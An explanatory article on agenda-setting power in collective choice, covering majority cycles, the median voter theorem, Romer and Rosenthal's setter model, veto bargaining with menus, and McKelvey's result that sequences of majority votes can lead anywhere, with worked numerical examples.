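# Agenda-setting power and control of the menu in collective choice

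## What an agenda is and how it can decide a vote

Agenda-setting power is influence over a group's decision that comes from controlling what the group votes on, rather than from casting votes. Committees, legislatures, shareholders' meetings and electorates almost never choose from every possible option. Before the members vote, someone draws up a short list and someone decides the order in which the items come up. Economists and political scientists have studied this stage of collective choice since the 1940s, when the Scottish economist Duncan Black began to analyse committees mathematically, though the Marquis de Condorcet had described its central puzzle in 1785.

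The *agenda* is the set of options that go to a vote, together with the order and rules of voting. The *setter* controls the agenda and may be a chair, a committee, a government or a piece of software. The *drafter* writes the options and may also control the order of votes. The *menu* is the list voters may pick from, and the *default* (also called the status quo or reversion point) is what happens if they reject every proposal. The default may differ from the present state of affairs, since rejecting a bill can trigger a return to a preset level of taxation or spending (Miller, 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*).

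### Three voters, three orders

Three people must choose one of three options. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. In two-way votes, A beats B with the support of voters 1 and 3, B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3.

Suppose they now vote as many committees do, with two options facing each other first and the winner facing the third.

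| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row. The option left out of the first vote wins each time, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out. If voter 1 is the chair, she puts B against C first, and A wins the final vote.

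This pattern, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, is called a *majority cycle*. It can occur even in large groups and with wide margins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same example with a group of any size divided into equal thirds, where two-thirds of the group holds each of these preferences.

What the three voters lack is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Had there been one, the order would not have mattered. It has to enter the voting at some point, it beats whatever it meets there, and then it beats everything that comes after. A Condorcet winner need not be anybody's favourite, either. Add to the example a compromise V that all three voters rank second, just below their own first choice. V beats A, B and C by two votes to one each,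 and the chair's control over the order is suddenly worthless. (It is worth a great deal again if the chair can keep V from coming up at all.)

A setter can also use a cycle to get a result that every voter likes less than another available option. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, a slightly worse version of C that each voter ranks immediately below C. The setter first puts C against B, then the winner against A, and then the winner of that vote against D. B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A because voters 2 and 3 both prefer D to A. The group ends up with D although all three voters prefer C. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no other option makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so D is not Pareto-optimal.

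How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Miller counts 216 ways three voters can rank three options, of which 12, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. If a very large number of voters picked their rankings at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, about half the time with 11, and about 85% of the time with 50. But random rankings are close to a worst case. Real opinions have structure, and researchers with access to full rankings have found few cycles. Parliamentary records can understate how common cycles are, because a parliament that chooses among several options by successive two-way votes never votes on every pair, so a cycle can occur without appearing in the record.

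Cycles are close to unavoidable when a group votes on how to divide a fixed sum. In Miller's example, three people divide 10 units. A split of 4, 4 and 2 beats one of 3, 3 and 4, because the first two people gain. A split of 2, 5 and 3 then beats 4, 4 and 2, because the second and third gain. But the original 3, 3 and 4 beats 2, 5 and 3, because the first and third gain. For any split, some majority can do better by taking from the remaining person.

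### Five voters on a line

Other decisions have a structure that rules cycles out. Say that a committee of five has to set a budget, and that its members would ideally spend 10, 25, 40, 70 and 90 thousand dollars. Those figures are their *ideal points*, the options they like best, as positions on a line. Suppose also that each member's preferences are *single-peaked*: of two budgets on the same side of her ideal point, she prefers the nearer. (Between one budget that is too small for her and one that is too large, she may go either way.)

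The member at 40 is the *median voter*, with as many ideal points on one side of hers as on the other. A budget of 40 beats any larger one, such as 55, because the members at 10, 25 and 40 all prefer it, and they are a majority. It also beats any smaller one, such as 30, because the members at 40, 70 and 90 prefer it. So 40 is the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, however unevenly their ideal points are spread along the line. Black proved this result, now called the median voter theorem, in 1948.

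A setter has little control over the result when one option would beat every other in a two-way vote and any member may propose it. A chair who favours high spending can propose only 70 and 90, but three of the five members prefer 40 to either, and any of them can propose it. Once proposed, 40 wins the sequence of two-way votes wherever the chair places it.

The result depends heavily on the options lying along one line. If the committee must settle two things at once, such as how much to spend and how to split the money between two projects, in general no option beats all the others. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, the *mean* voter's favourite is unbeatable, but only if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that under simple majority rule, when no option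 beats all the others, a series of votes can lead to almost any option.

### What a setter can control

"Controlling the agenda" can mean at least four different powers, though people often speak of it as one. A setter may hold any of them without the others.

The bluntest form of agenda control is keeping an option off the menu. In the budget example, the median voter was protected only because members were free to propose 40. If 70 is the only proposal against a default of zero, and members judge by plain distance from their ideal points, the members at 40, 70 and 90 vote for it. The budget is then 70, although a majority would have preferred 40. Similarly, in the three-voter example, A, B and C form a cycle, but the compromise V beats all three, so the order of votes is worth controlling only if the chair leaves V out.

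A setter can get much the same effect by writing the content of the options. A drafter who wants high spending doesn't have to suppress anybody's proposal if hers is the only one. She just has to pick a number that the median voter will still accept over the default. The best-known model of agenda power, by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, examines how high that number can go. Black deliberately left drafting out of his theory of voting, which was a reasonable way to start. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, he wrote that "we do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" and took it as given that someone had put them forward.

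The value of these two powers depends on the rules about amendments. Under a *closed rule*, members can only accept or reject a proposal as it stands, while under an *open rule* others may amend it. With a default of zero, the budget of 70 passes by three votes to two under a closed rule. Under an open rule, with the same voters, default and first draft, the member at 25 moves to replace 70 with 40. The amendment passes by three to two, and 40 then beats zero by four to one.

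The three-voter table illustrates control over the order of votes. The usual setting for such control is the *amendment agenda*, a sequence of two-way votes in which each winner faces the next proposal. Black thought that the later a motion enters, the better its chance of adoption. Niemi and Gretlein (1985), in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*, turned this into a theorem and drew advice from it for an agenda setter. If she has no idea which option would win each two-way vote, she should order the options from her least favourite to her favourite. If she does know, and there is no Condorcet winner, some particular order is best for her, and it may not put her favourite last.

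The remaining power is control over when voting stops. Many parliaments in continental Europe and Latin America vote on rival bills one at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. Suppose the committee votes this way on budgets of 70, then 40, then 25, and members support any budget they prefer to the default of zero. The 70 passes three to two, and nobody votes on 40. So a Condorcet winner can be on the menu, with everyone aware of it, and still lose because voting stops before reaching it. Miller points out that if members instead support a bill only when they prefer it to everything still to come, later bills gain the advantage. A setter therefore has to know how members decide their votes before she can tell whether to place her preferred bill early or late.

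### Sincere and far-sighted voting

The standard way to describe this difference in how members think is to distinguish *sincere* from *far-sighted* voters. Sincere voters back whichever option they prefer in the current vote. Far-sighted voters work out where each result would lead and vote to reach the final outcome they prefer, even if that means voting against an option they like.

Miller's illustration comes from the US Congress of the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem, regularly moved amendments to deny federal money to states with segregated schools. Consider a bill for federal aid to education, with three blocs in the House, none of them a majority:

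| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Bill with amendment | Bill alone | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Bill alone | No bill | Bill with amendment |
| Republicans | No bill | Bill with amendment | Bill alone |

The House votes first on the amendment and then on the bill. If everyone votes sincerely, Northern Democrats and Republicans pass the amendment, then Southern Democrats and Republicans defeat the amended bill. This leaves the default in place, which is the Northern Democrats' worst outcome. If the Northern Democrats had looked ahead, they would have voted against the amendment they favoured, and the unamended bill would have passed with Southern Democratic votes. The Republicans could not have prevented this by voting differently.

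The bill failed, as sincere voting predicts. Members may have voted sincerely because a far-sighted vote would have meant opposing a civil rights amendment in front of constituents who cared about it. It is less certain that the preferences formed a cycle. Republicans may have liked the amended bill least and backed the amendment only to defeat the bill, in which case the unamended bill was the Condorcet winner. The voting record is consistent with either possibility.

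Voters' foresight limits a setter's power in some cases but not in others. In the three-voter example, putting A against B first and holding C back gives C when everyone votes sincerely. Far-sighted voters see that A would go on to lose to C, while B would beat it. They therefore treat the first vote as a choice between C and B, and B wins. But the other two orders lead to A and C, so a chair who knows that the voters look ahead can still get any of the three. Where a Condorcet winner is on the agenda, Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves that far-sighted voters choose it under any sequence of two-way votes, including the kind that stops at the first majority. In the budget example, the members at 10, 25 and 40 would reject 70 because they know that 40 comes next.

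They can do so only if 40 comes next. If nobody has put 40 on the agenda, the same members must choose between 70 and nothing, and thinking ahead gets them no better a result than sincere voting did.

Groups that ask an AI system to write their options are open to this problem. A language model, a program that generates text, can read what the members have said and draft a few statements or policies for them to rank. The members may keep full control of the voting and still never see the option that most of them would have preferred.

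## One proposal against a default

When the budget committee had to choose between 70 and a default of zero, 70 passed, but the setter could have asked for more. The median member, at 40, is as far from 80 as from zero, so 80 would also have passed (assuming that a member who is indifferent votes yes). Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far a setter in this position can go and found that the limit depends heavily on what happens if the voters reject the proposal.

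### The setter's problem

The setter is an official who drafts a spending proposal for a referendum and wants the largest budget that will pass. There is only one vote, held under a closed rule. The law fixes the default beforehand, for example at zero or at last year's budget, and the setter cannot change it. Everyone votes, and the setter knows everyone's preferences.

The idea that officials want as much money as possible comes from William Niskanen's work on bureaucracies, and other economists had criticised it before 1978. Romer and Rosenthal defended it for the cases they had in mind. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools, and may also enjoy running a bigger department. Both motives lead him to ask for more than the typical voter wants. The assumption matters little, because a setter who wants a large but limited budget behaves the same way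 until she reaches the budget she likes best.

The monopoly matters more. When only one official may draft the proposal, the median voter has no better offer to wait for.

The limit is easy to derive when preferences are symmetric, so that each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to her ideal point. Call the default q and the proposal x, with x larger than q. The halfway mark between them is (q + x)/2, and everyone whose ideal point is at or above that mark votes yes. The proposal passes as long as the median ideal point, m, is at or above it too:

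m ≥ (q + x)/2, which is the same as x ≤ 2m − q.

So when the default q is below the median ideal point m, the setter gets the smaller of 2m − q and her own ideal budget. With a median ideal point of 100, the results are as follows.

| Default | Setter who wants as much as possible | Setter whose ideal is 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 40 | 160 | 150 |
| 0 | 200 | 150 |
| 130 | 130 | 130 |

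A setter who proposes the largest budget the median voter will accept leaves that voter exactly as well off as under the default. If the default is zero and this budget is 200, the median voter is indifferent between it and having no schools at all.

When the default is 130, a majority thinks spending is too high. Any increase would lose, so the setter keeps the default. The same majority would vote for a cut, but only the setter can propose one.

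### Why a bad default helps the setter

Lowering the default from 80 to zero raised the budget from 120 to 200, although the voters wanted the same things as before. Romer and Rosenthal's Proposition 2 extends this to voters whose preferences are single-peaked but not necessarily symmetric. Take a voter who would choose 150 over a default of 80. Her ideal point must be above 80, or she would have preferred to stay there. She therefore likes 40 even less than 80, and she would also choose 150 over a default of 40. Lowering the default can never cost a proposal a vote, so the largest budget that can pass either rises or stays the same. (The proposition applies when the default is below the median ideal and the same tax schedule pays for the default and the proposal.)

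Proposition 1 covers defaults that differ in other ways, provided voters agree on which is worse. If every voter finds one default at least as good as another, and some find it better, the setter gets at least as large a budget when the worse one applies. This is because a voter who accepts a proposal over the better default will also accept it over the worse one.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do so. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition affects whether to build but not how large the new bridge should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a project so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one. That outcome is not Pareto-optimal, and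 it can arise without a majority cycle when a single drafter controls the proposal and the default is bad enough.

By the same logic, voters may gain when the setter can levy some tax without their approval, a result that Romer and Rosenthal themselves called paradoxical. If every dollar needs a vote, the default is zero, and with a median ideal of 100 the budget is 200. If the setter can raise 80 without a vote, rejecting her proposal no longer closes the schools, so her threat is weaker and the budget falls to 120. Everyone whose ideal is below 160 is better off, including the median voter. If the setter can raise 100 without a vote, the budget is 100, the median voter's favourite. Beyond that point the budget rises again, but even a setter who can raise 130 without a vote leaves the voters with a budget of 130 instead of 200.

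Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to bills before the US Congress in the mid-1970s. The bills would have made Congress review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, in order to weed out unneeded ones. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that the reform would do the opposite for programmes that a majority would never allow to die. Congressional committees swamped with reviews might let agencies write their own proposals, and Congress would then have to choose between the agency's figure and nothing. They thought a default above zero would control spending better. They acknowledged that this application went beyond their formal model, and it also depends on the agencies keeping control of the drafting.

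Oregon's school districts offered a way to test the theory. Each district's default grew by a fixed percentage from a tax base set in 1916, so defaults varied widely for reasons that had little to do with what parents wanted in the 1970s.

### The voter who decides

The formula makes the median voter decisive only because it assumes symmetric preferences. In general, a setter who wants the largest budget has to know how large a budget each voter would accept, which can be quite different from the budget that voter likes best.

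Suppose that three voters have ideal budgets of 80, 100 and 120, and that the default is zero. The voter at 80 wants a modest school but dreads having none, so she would accept up to 190. The voter at 100 would accept up to 150, and the voter at 120 up to 170. The setter needs two votes, so she proposes 170. The voters at 80 and 120 pass it, although the median voter objects. The voter at 120 casts the deciding vote, since she would reject anything higher.

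In the bridge example, as the old bridge gets better, the deciding vote moves from the median voter to each of the other two and back again. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that Niskanen and others had been wrong to give the middle group a special role in this kind of process. Knowing the median voter's favourite budget is therefore not enough to estimate a setter's power.

The bridge example also gives a reason to let one official control the agenda. Keeping the old bridge is not a point on the line of possible budgets for the new one, so majority voting can cycle even though every voter's preferences over those budgets are single-peaked. Depending on the old bridge's condition, open competition between proposals may have no stable result, whereas a single take-it-or-leave-it vote always produces a decision. It also saves time, though Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that dictators have the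 same advantage.

### Offering a menu when preferences are hidden

All of this assumes that the setter knows exactly what will pass. If she overestimates it even slightly, her proposal can fail. A setter who believes that the median ideal is 100 and faces a default of zero proposes 200. If the median ideal is actually 99, the most that can pass is 198, so her proposal fails and the default of zero remains.

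In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) study what a proposer should do when he is unsure what a single veto player wants. The veto player could be a president deciding on a bill from Congress or an organisation deciding on its search committee's candidates. The default is 0 and the proposer's ideal point is 1. The veto player prefers whatever is nearest to her own ideal point, v. She knows v, but the proposer knows only how likely each value of v is.

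The proposer may offer a menu instead of a single option. The veto player picks one item from it or rejects them all. At one extreme, the proposer offers everything between 0 and 1, which Kartik and colleagues call *full delegation*. At the other, *no compromise*, the proposer offers only 1. Interval menus, written [c, 1], lie between these extremes and contain every option from some minimum c up to 1.

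Any interval menu is better for the proposer than offering its lowest item alone. If he offers only 0.6, a veto player whose ideal is 0.9 takes 0.6. If he offers everything from 0.6 to 1, she takes 0.9. A veto player whose ideal is below 0.6 chooses as before. The difficult decision is how low to set the minimum. A lower minimum avoids some vetoes, but it also lets some veto players who would have accepted more take less.

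As an example of this trade-off, suppose the proposer's payoff equals the outcome and a veto gives him nothing. Suppose also that the ideal v lies between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − v), so low ideals are more likely than high ones. The probability that v is below t is then 2t − t².

If the proposer offers everything, the veto player takes her ideal point v, and his expected payoff is the average of v, which is 1/3. If he makes a single offer a, she accepts when v is at least a/2, which has probability (1 − a/2)², so his expected payoff is a(1 − a/2)². This is highest at a = 2/3, where she accepts with probability 4/9 and his expected payoff is 8/27, or about 0.296. If he offers only 1, she accepts with probability 1/4 and his expected payoff is 1/4.

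With an interval menu, a veto player whose ideal is below c/2 rejects everything, one between c/2 and c takes c, and one above c takes her ideal. His expected payoff is

c(c − 3c²/4) + (1/3 − c² + 2c³/3) = 1/3 − c³/12.

Every increase in the minimum therefore costs him something, and his best choice is to exclude nothing.

Removing the options between 0.4 and 0.6 from the full menu shows why. Veto players with ideals in the lower half of the gap drop to 0.4, and those with ideals in the upper half move up to 0.6. Because low ideals are more common, 11% of veto players move down and only 9% move up, so the average outcome falls slightly.

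The ranking reverses if high ideals are more likely than low ones. The table below adds the mirror-image case, with density 2v.

| What the proposer offers | Payoff when low ideals are likelier | Payoff when high ideals are likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Everything from 1/2 to 1 | 0.323 | 0.677 |
| Only 2/3 | 0.296 | 0.593 |
| Only 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

If all ideals between 0 and 1 are equally likely, every interval menu gives the proposer 1/2 on average, including the menu that contains only 1. If the most likely ideal is somewhere in the middle, the best menu often starts in the middle too. Kartik and colleagues prove their results against a wide range of alternatives, including lotteries and several rounds of bargaining, so when the conditions for full delegation hold, the proposer could not do better with a more complex procedure.

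The proposer's attitude to risk also matters. If high ideals are still likelier but he now wants to minimise the squared distance between the outcome and 1, a veto hurts him disproportionately. Offering only 1, his best choice before, now gives an average loss of 0.250. Offering everything gives 0.167, and the best interval menu, [1/2, 1], gives 0.161. In general, a more risk-averse proposer offers more choice, and a sufficiently risk-averse one offers everything.

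If the proposer becomes more confident that the veto player's wishes are close to his own, he offers her less choice, because he is less worried about a veto. Most economic theories of delegation predict the opposite, because in them a principal gives an agent freedom in order to benefit from her expertise, and gives her more freedom when their interests are closer. Both motives are presumably at work in practice, so it is hard to tell from the breadth of a menu how much the two sides agree.

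If he knows that v is at least 0.2, he also has no reason to compromise by offering less than 0.4, since every possible veto player would accept 0.4. This is Romer and Rosenthal's formula applied to the least favourable veto player he might face.

Kartik and colleagues give the example of a 2007 bill to fund the Iraq war, in which Congress set a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing American troops. President George W. Bush vetoed the bill, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. The bill that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left the president much more discretion. Congress had the sole right to draft the bill, but it could not secure the deadline because the president held a veto and wanted something so different.

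### What the voter does not know

In these models the voter knows what she wants and what each option would bring. If she is unsure about either, the proposer can do more but also faces a new problem.

In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) let the proposer commission a study from which the veto player learns something about her own ideal point, which neither of them knows at the start. When her losses grow with the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal point, she accepts any proposal up to twice her *expected* ideal point, so the proposer has a reason to change that expectation.

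Suppose her ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the proposer's payoff again equals the outcome. Her expected ideal is 0, so without further information she accepts nothing above the default. If she privately learned her exact ideal point from a study, a proposal of 1 would pass only when her ideal was at least 1/2, which is a quarter of the time. The proposer does best with a study that reveals only whether her ideal point is above or below zero. If it is above, her expected ideal is 1/2 and she accepts 1, so he gets his favourite outcome half the time. She accepts 1 even when her true ideal is 0.1 and the default would suit her much better.

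Partial information of this kind helps the proposer when the two sides start far apart. If the veto player's ideal point is certain to be above the default, the proposer cannot do better than telling her nothing. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated the power of agenda setters, who usually argue for their proposals as well as write them.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) examines a new problem, distrust by a responder who may be unable to evaluate the proposal at all. The proposer picks one policy from a set of workable ones, and the responder has to ask why he picked that one.

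In the main example, there are eight workable policies. Each gives the proposer a random amount x, averaging 1, and gives the responder 2 − x, while the default gives both of them nothing. A policy drawn at random would benefit both sides 86% of the time. The responder can tell what a proposal is worth with probability 1/4, and otherwise she has to decide blind. If she always approved blind, the proposer would too often choose the policy that was best for him and bad for her. If she never did, he would have no reason to propose such a policy, and she would be turning down good offers. In the only equilibrium, she approves blind about 17% of the time.

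The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in 84% of cases, yet only 34% of his proposals pass. Both sides would do better if he gave up his power of selection and the policy were chosen at random. His expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and hers from 0.10 to 1.03. A wider choice of policies makes the result worse, because it gives him more room to select in his own favour.

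Requiring the proposer to offer a menu can help the responder even when she cannot evaluate any of the policies on it. If he makes a single proposal, she approves it only if he had three or fewer policies to choose from. If he must offer two and she picks one at random, she approves if he had up to six. His second-favourite policy is usually less extreme than his favourite, so the average offer is better for her.

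But requiring a menu can make approval less likely if the menu is narrow compared with the number of policies available. When the responder can judge proposals a quarter of the time, as in the earlier example, and the proposer has eight or more policies to choose from, requiring a pair lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. This happens because a responder who cannot judge the pair always rejects it. So a rule requiring several options may make deals easier or harder to reach, depending on how many available policies are left off the menu.

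### Asking again

The setter in the 1978 model can make only one proposal. Real setters can often make another if the first fails, and it is not obvious whether this makes them stronger. A second chance makes a high first proposal less risky but also gives voters a reason to refuse and wait.

*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) models how the setter chooses what to propose. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) describes the model as one in which the setter does not know who will turn out, the law limits how many votes she may hold, and voters judge each proposal without considering that another may follow. A setter who wants the highest expected budget then plans a series of proposals, each lower than the last.

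A simplified version shows why. Suppose the default is zero and, depending on turnout, the largest budget that can pass on a given day is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. With one vote, the setter's best proposal is 100, which is certain to pass. With two votes, she should start at 150. It passes half the time, and if it fails she can still propose 100, so she expects 125. With three votes, she should start at 162.5 and expects about 139. Each extra vote lets her gamble on a good turnout, since she can propose a smaller budget if the first one fails.

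This works because the voters do not look ahead. In *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, Rosenthal and Zame (2022) revised the model for two votes, so that voters anticipate the second proposal and the setter takes this into account when she makes the first.

Far-sighted voters could take away nearly all of a setter's power. Economists call the same problem in monopoly theory the Coase conjecture. A seller who cannot promise to keep her price up will cut it once the keenest buyers have bought. Those buyers expect the cut and wait, so patient buyers end up paying little more than the least keen among them would pay. A setter who makes one concession after another would seem to face the same problem.

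In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) study a proposer who can make as many proposals as he likes to a veto player whose ideal point he doesn't know. Both lose a little with each delay. Suppose that the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the veto player's ideal is 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 otherwise. A veto player at 0.4 would accept anything up to 0.8, so either type would accept 0.8. The proposer would like to get 1 from a veto player at 0.7, who would accept it if the only alternative were the default. But if he offers 1 first and she refuses, he will suspect that she is at 0.4 and lower his offer to 0.8. She prefers 0.8 to 1, so she refuses and waits. The paper shows that the proposer may be able to avoid this problem.

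The proposer can solve this problem by starting with a low offer, just under 0.4. A veto player at 0.4 accepts it because it is almost exactly what she wants. One at 0.7 rejects it because it is slightly worse for her than getting 1 in the next round. The proposer infers from her refusal that she is at 0.7, so he no longer has any reason to make concessions. He proposes 1, and she accepts. On average he ends up with about 0.88, as much as if he could have committed at the outset to a menu of 0.4 and 1.

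Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. A seller of goods cannot do it, because every buyer likes a low price and the most eager would accept first. In veto bargaining, an offer can be too low for someone who wants more. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, patient players have an equilibrium in which the proposer does almost as well as he could by committing to a plan in advance. The result also holds for a committee that decides by majority, with the median member in place of the veto player, if the proposer learns only whether each proposal passed and not how the members voted.

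But the same situation can have another equilibrium, in which the proposer starts high, gives way quickly and ends up with roughly what full delegation would have given him. Whether this is worse for him than making a single final offer depends on which ideals are more likely. When low ideals are more likely, as in the first column of the table above, full delegation is the best he can do, and repeated offers give him about 0.333, compared with 0.296 for the best single offer. When high ideals are more likely, he gets only about 0.667 in this equilibrium, but could have had 0.750 by making one final offer of 1.

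Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do, which Ali and colleagues interpret as a matter of norms. If people expect a proposer to back down after a refusal, being able to propose again can leave him worse off than if he could propose only once. Norms have this effect only when the proposer does not know the veto player's preferences. David Primo showed in 2002 that if the proposer knows the veto player's ideal point, repeated bargaining has only one equilibrium outcome.

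## Majority votes that can lead anywhere

When a committee sets a single budget, the setter's proposal has to beat the default in a vote, which limits how far she can move the budget. If there are two budgets to set and she can hold as many votes as she likes, this limit can disappear. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when every option loses to some other option, a setter can lead a committee from any starting point to any other by a series of majority votes. Every member can even like the end point less than the starting point.

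### Four votes to a worse budget

Three voters are revising a town's budgets for roads and schools. Each option is a pair of numbers, the change in roads spending and the change in schools spending, in thousands of dollars. For example, (2, 2) raises both budgets by $2,000, and (−1, 0) cuts roads by $1,000 and leaves schools alone. Voter 1 wants no change, so her ideal point is (0, 0). Voter 2 wants $6,000 more for roads, so hers is (6, 0), and voter 3 wants $6,000 more for schools, so hers is (0, 6). Each voter prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal point in straight-line distance. Economists call such preferences *Euclidean*.

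The current option is (2, 2). To move the committee, the setter draws a line through two voters' ideal points and reflects the current option across it. Every point on the line is equally far from the option and its reflection, so both voters are indifferent between the two. A proposal just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both ideal points than the current option is, so it passes with those two votes out of three.

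The coordinates of every point on the line through the ideal points of voters 2 and 3 add up to 6. The reflection of (2, 2) across this line is (4, 4), so the setter proposes (3.9, 3.9). She then does the same with the other pairs. The table gives each voter's distance from the current option and then from the proposal.

| Current option | Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
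| (2, 2) | (3.9, 3.9) | 2.83 → 5.52 | 4.47 → 4.43 | 4.47 → 4.43 |
| (3.9, 3.9) | (3.9, −3.8) | 5.52 → 5.45 | 4.43 → 4.34 | 4.43 → 10.55 |
| (3.9, −3.8) | (−3.8, −3.8) | 5.45 → 5.37 | 4.34 → 10.51 | 10.55 → 10.51 |
| (−3.8, −3.8) | (9.7, 9.7) | 5.37 → 13.72 | 10.51 → 10.38 | 10.51 → 10.38 |

In every row, two distances fall and one rises, so every proposal passes by two votes to one. Voters 2 and 3 pass the first proposal, voters 1 and 2 the second, voters 1 and 3 the third, and voters 2 and 3 the last.

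The setter now ends the voting. The committee has raised both budgets by 9.7, although nobody wanted to raise either by more than 6. All three voters prefer the option they began with, because it was closer to their ideal points. Voter 1's distance from her ideal point has grown from 2.83 to 13.72, and the distance for Voters 2 and 3 has grown from 4.47 to 10.38 each.

This can happen because the result of a majority vote depends on how many people gain, not on how much. In the first vote, two members gain 0.04 each and the third loses 2.69. The setter imposes the large loss on a different member in the second vote and on another in the third, and the small gains never offset the large losses.

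### What McKelvey assumed

The theorem requires a policy space with at least two dimensions and no Condorcet winner. Voters must also vote sincerely, and the agenda setter must know their preferences, choose every proposal, and decide when to stop.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, pointed out further conditions, most of which McKelvey had recognised but not explored. Voters must act on very small differences. The setter must be free to put up any number of proposals, however much they differ from one another. The default must also be allowed to enter the voting first.

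The path to (9.7, 9.7) is fragile in all these respects. If voter 2's ideal point had been (5.8, 0) instead of (6, 0), the first proposal would have lost. The setter could allow for such errors by stopping further short of each reflection, but progress would be slower. If any member could propose (2, 2) again after the fourth vote, it would win unanimously.

The order of voting matters just as much. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default last. Under that order, (9.7, 9.7) would face the default, (2, 2), at the end and lose by three votes to none. Feld and colleagues point out that under this rule the setter can get only what beats the default directly. She might as well skip the intermediate votes and make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, as Romer and Rosenthal's setter does.

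The assumption about distances matters much less. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to any voters with continuous preferences, as long as no two of them have the same preferences near any point. A setter can then generally get from almost any option to almost any other. The extension also covers voting rules other than one person, one vote, provided that however the voters split into two camps, exactly one camp can decide.

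### Why stable points are rare

None of this would matter much if most committees had a Condorcet winner. The median voter theorem guarantees one when the options lie on a single line and voters' preferences are single-peaked. In 1967 Charles Plott derived the conditions for one to exist in two or more dimensions.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains the condition with *median lines*, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If an option lies off a median line, moving it straight towards the line brings it closer to everyone whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it. With an odd number of voters, those people are a majority, so an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it.

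This requirement is very demanding. If no two voters share an ideal point, one voter's ideal point must be exactly at the unbeaten option. The other voters' ideal points must form pairs, with the two points in each pair on opposite sides of that option and in a straight line with it.

Five voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) meet the condition, and (0, 0) beats everything else. Suppose the voter at (0, 4) moves slightly, to (0.4, 4). The option (0.2, −0.01) is then nearer than (0, 0) to her and to the voters at (4, 0) and (0, −4), so it beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. Every other option can also be beaten, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner, and McKelvey's theorem applies to the whole plane.

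Adding voters doesn't remove the need for balance. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to electorates large enough to treat as a continuous spread of opinion. If voters prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point, any wedge extending from the stable point must contain exactly as many voters' ideal points as the opposite wedge.

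A stable point is easier to get with an even number of voters, because a challenger needs more than half the votes and a tie leaves the current option in place. Suppose that four voters' ideal points are the corners of a four-sided figure. No move away from the point where the diagonals cross gets closer to both ends of a diagonal, so a challenger wins at most two of the three votes it needs. If one voter's ideal point shifts a little, the crossing point shifts too, but it still can't be beaten. Stable points quickly become rare in larger groups, however. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, proved that if ideal points in two dimensions are random draws from the same population, the chance of a stable point is already below 1% with 22 voters.

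Norman Schofield asked how many dimensions it generally takes for stability to disappear. He and McKelvey studied this for rules that require any given number of votes, in work that includes *Structural Instability of the Core*. The *core* is the set of unbeaten options. But Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, found that their proofs were wrong. According to Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, they had calculated the dimensions for a mathematical object that was not quite the core.

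Saari showed that if there are n voters and a proposal needs q votes, where q is less than n, a voter's ideal point can be unbeaten, and stay unbeaten when preferences shift slightly, only if there are at most 2q − n dimensions. Under simple majority rule, the limit is one dimension for an odd number of voters and two for an even number. If 35 people vote and a proposal needs 30 votes, the limit is 25. Robust stable points are possible within these limits but not necessarily likely, as Tovey's result for even numbers shows.

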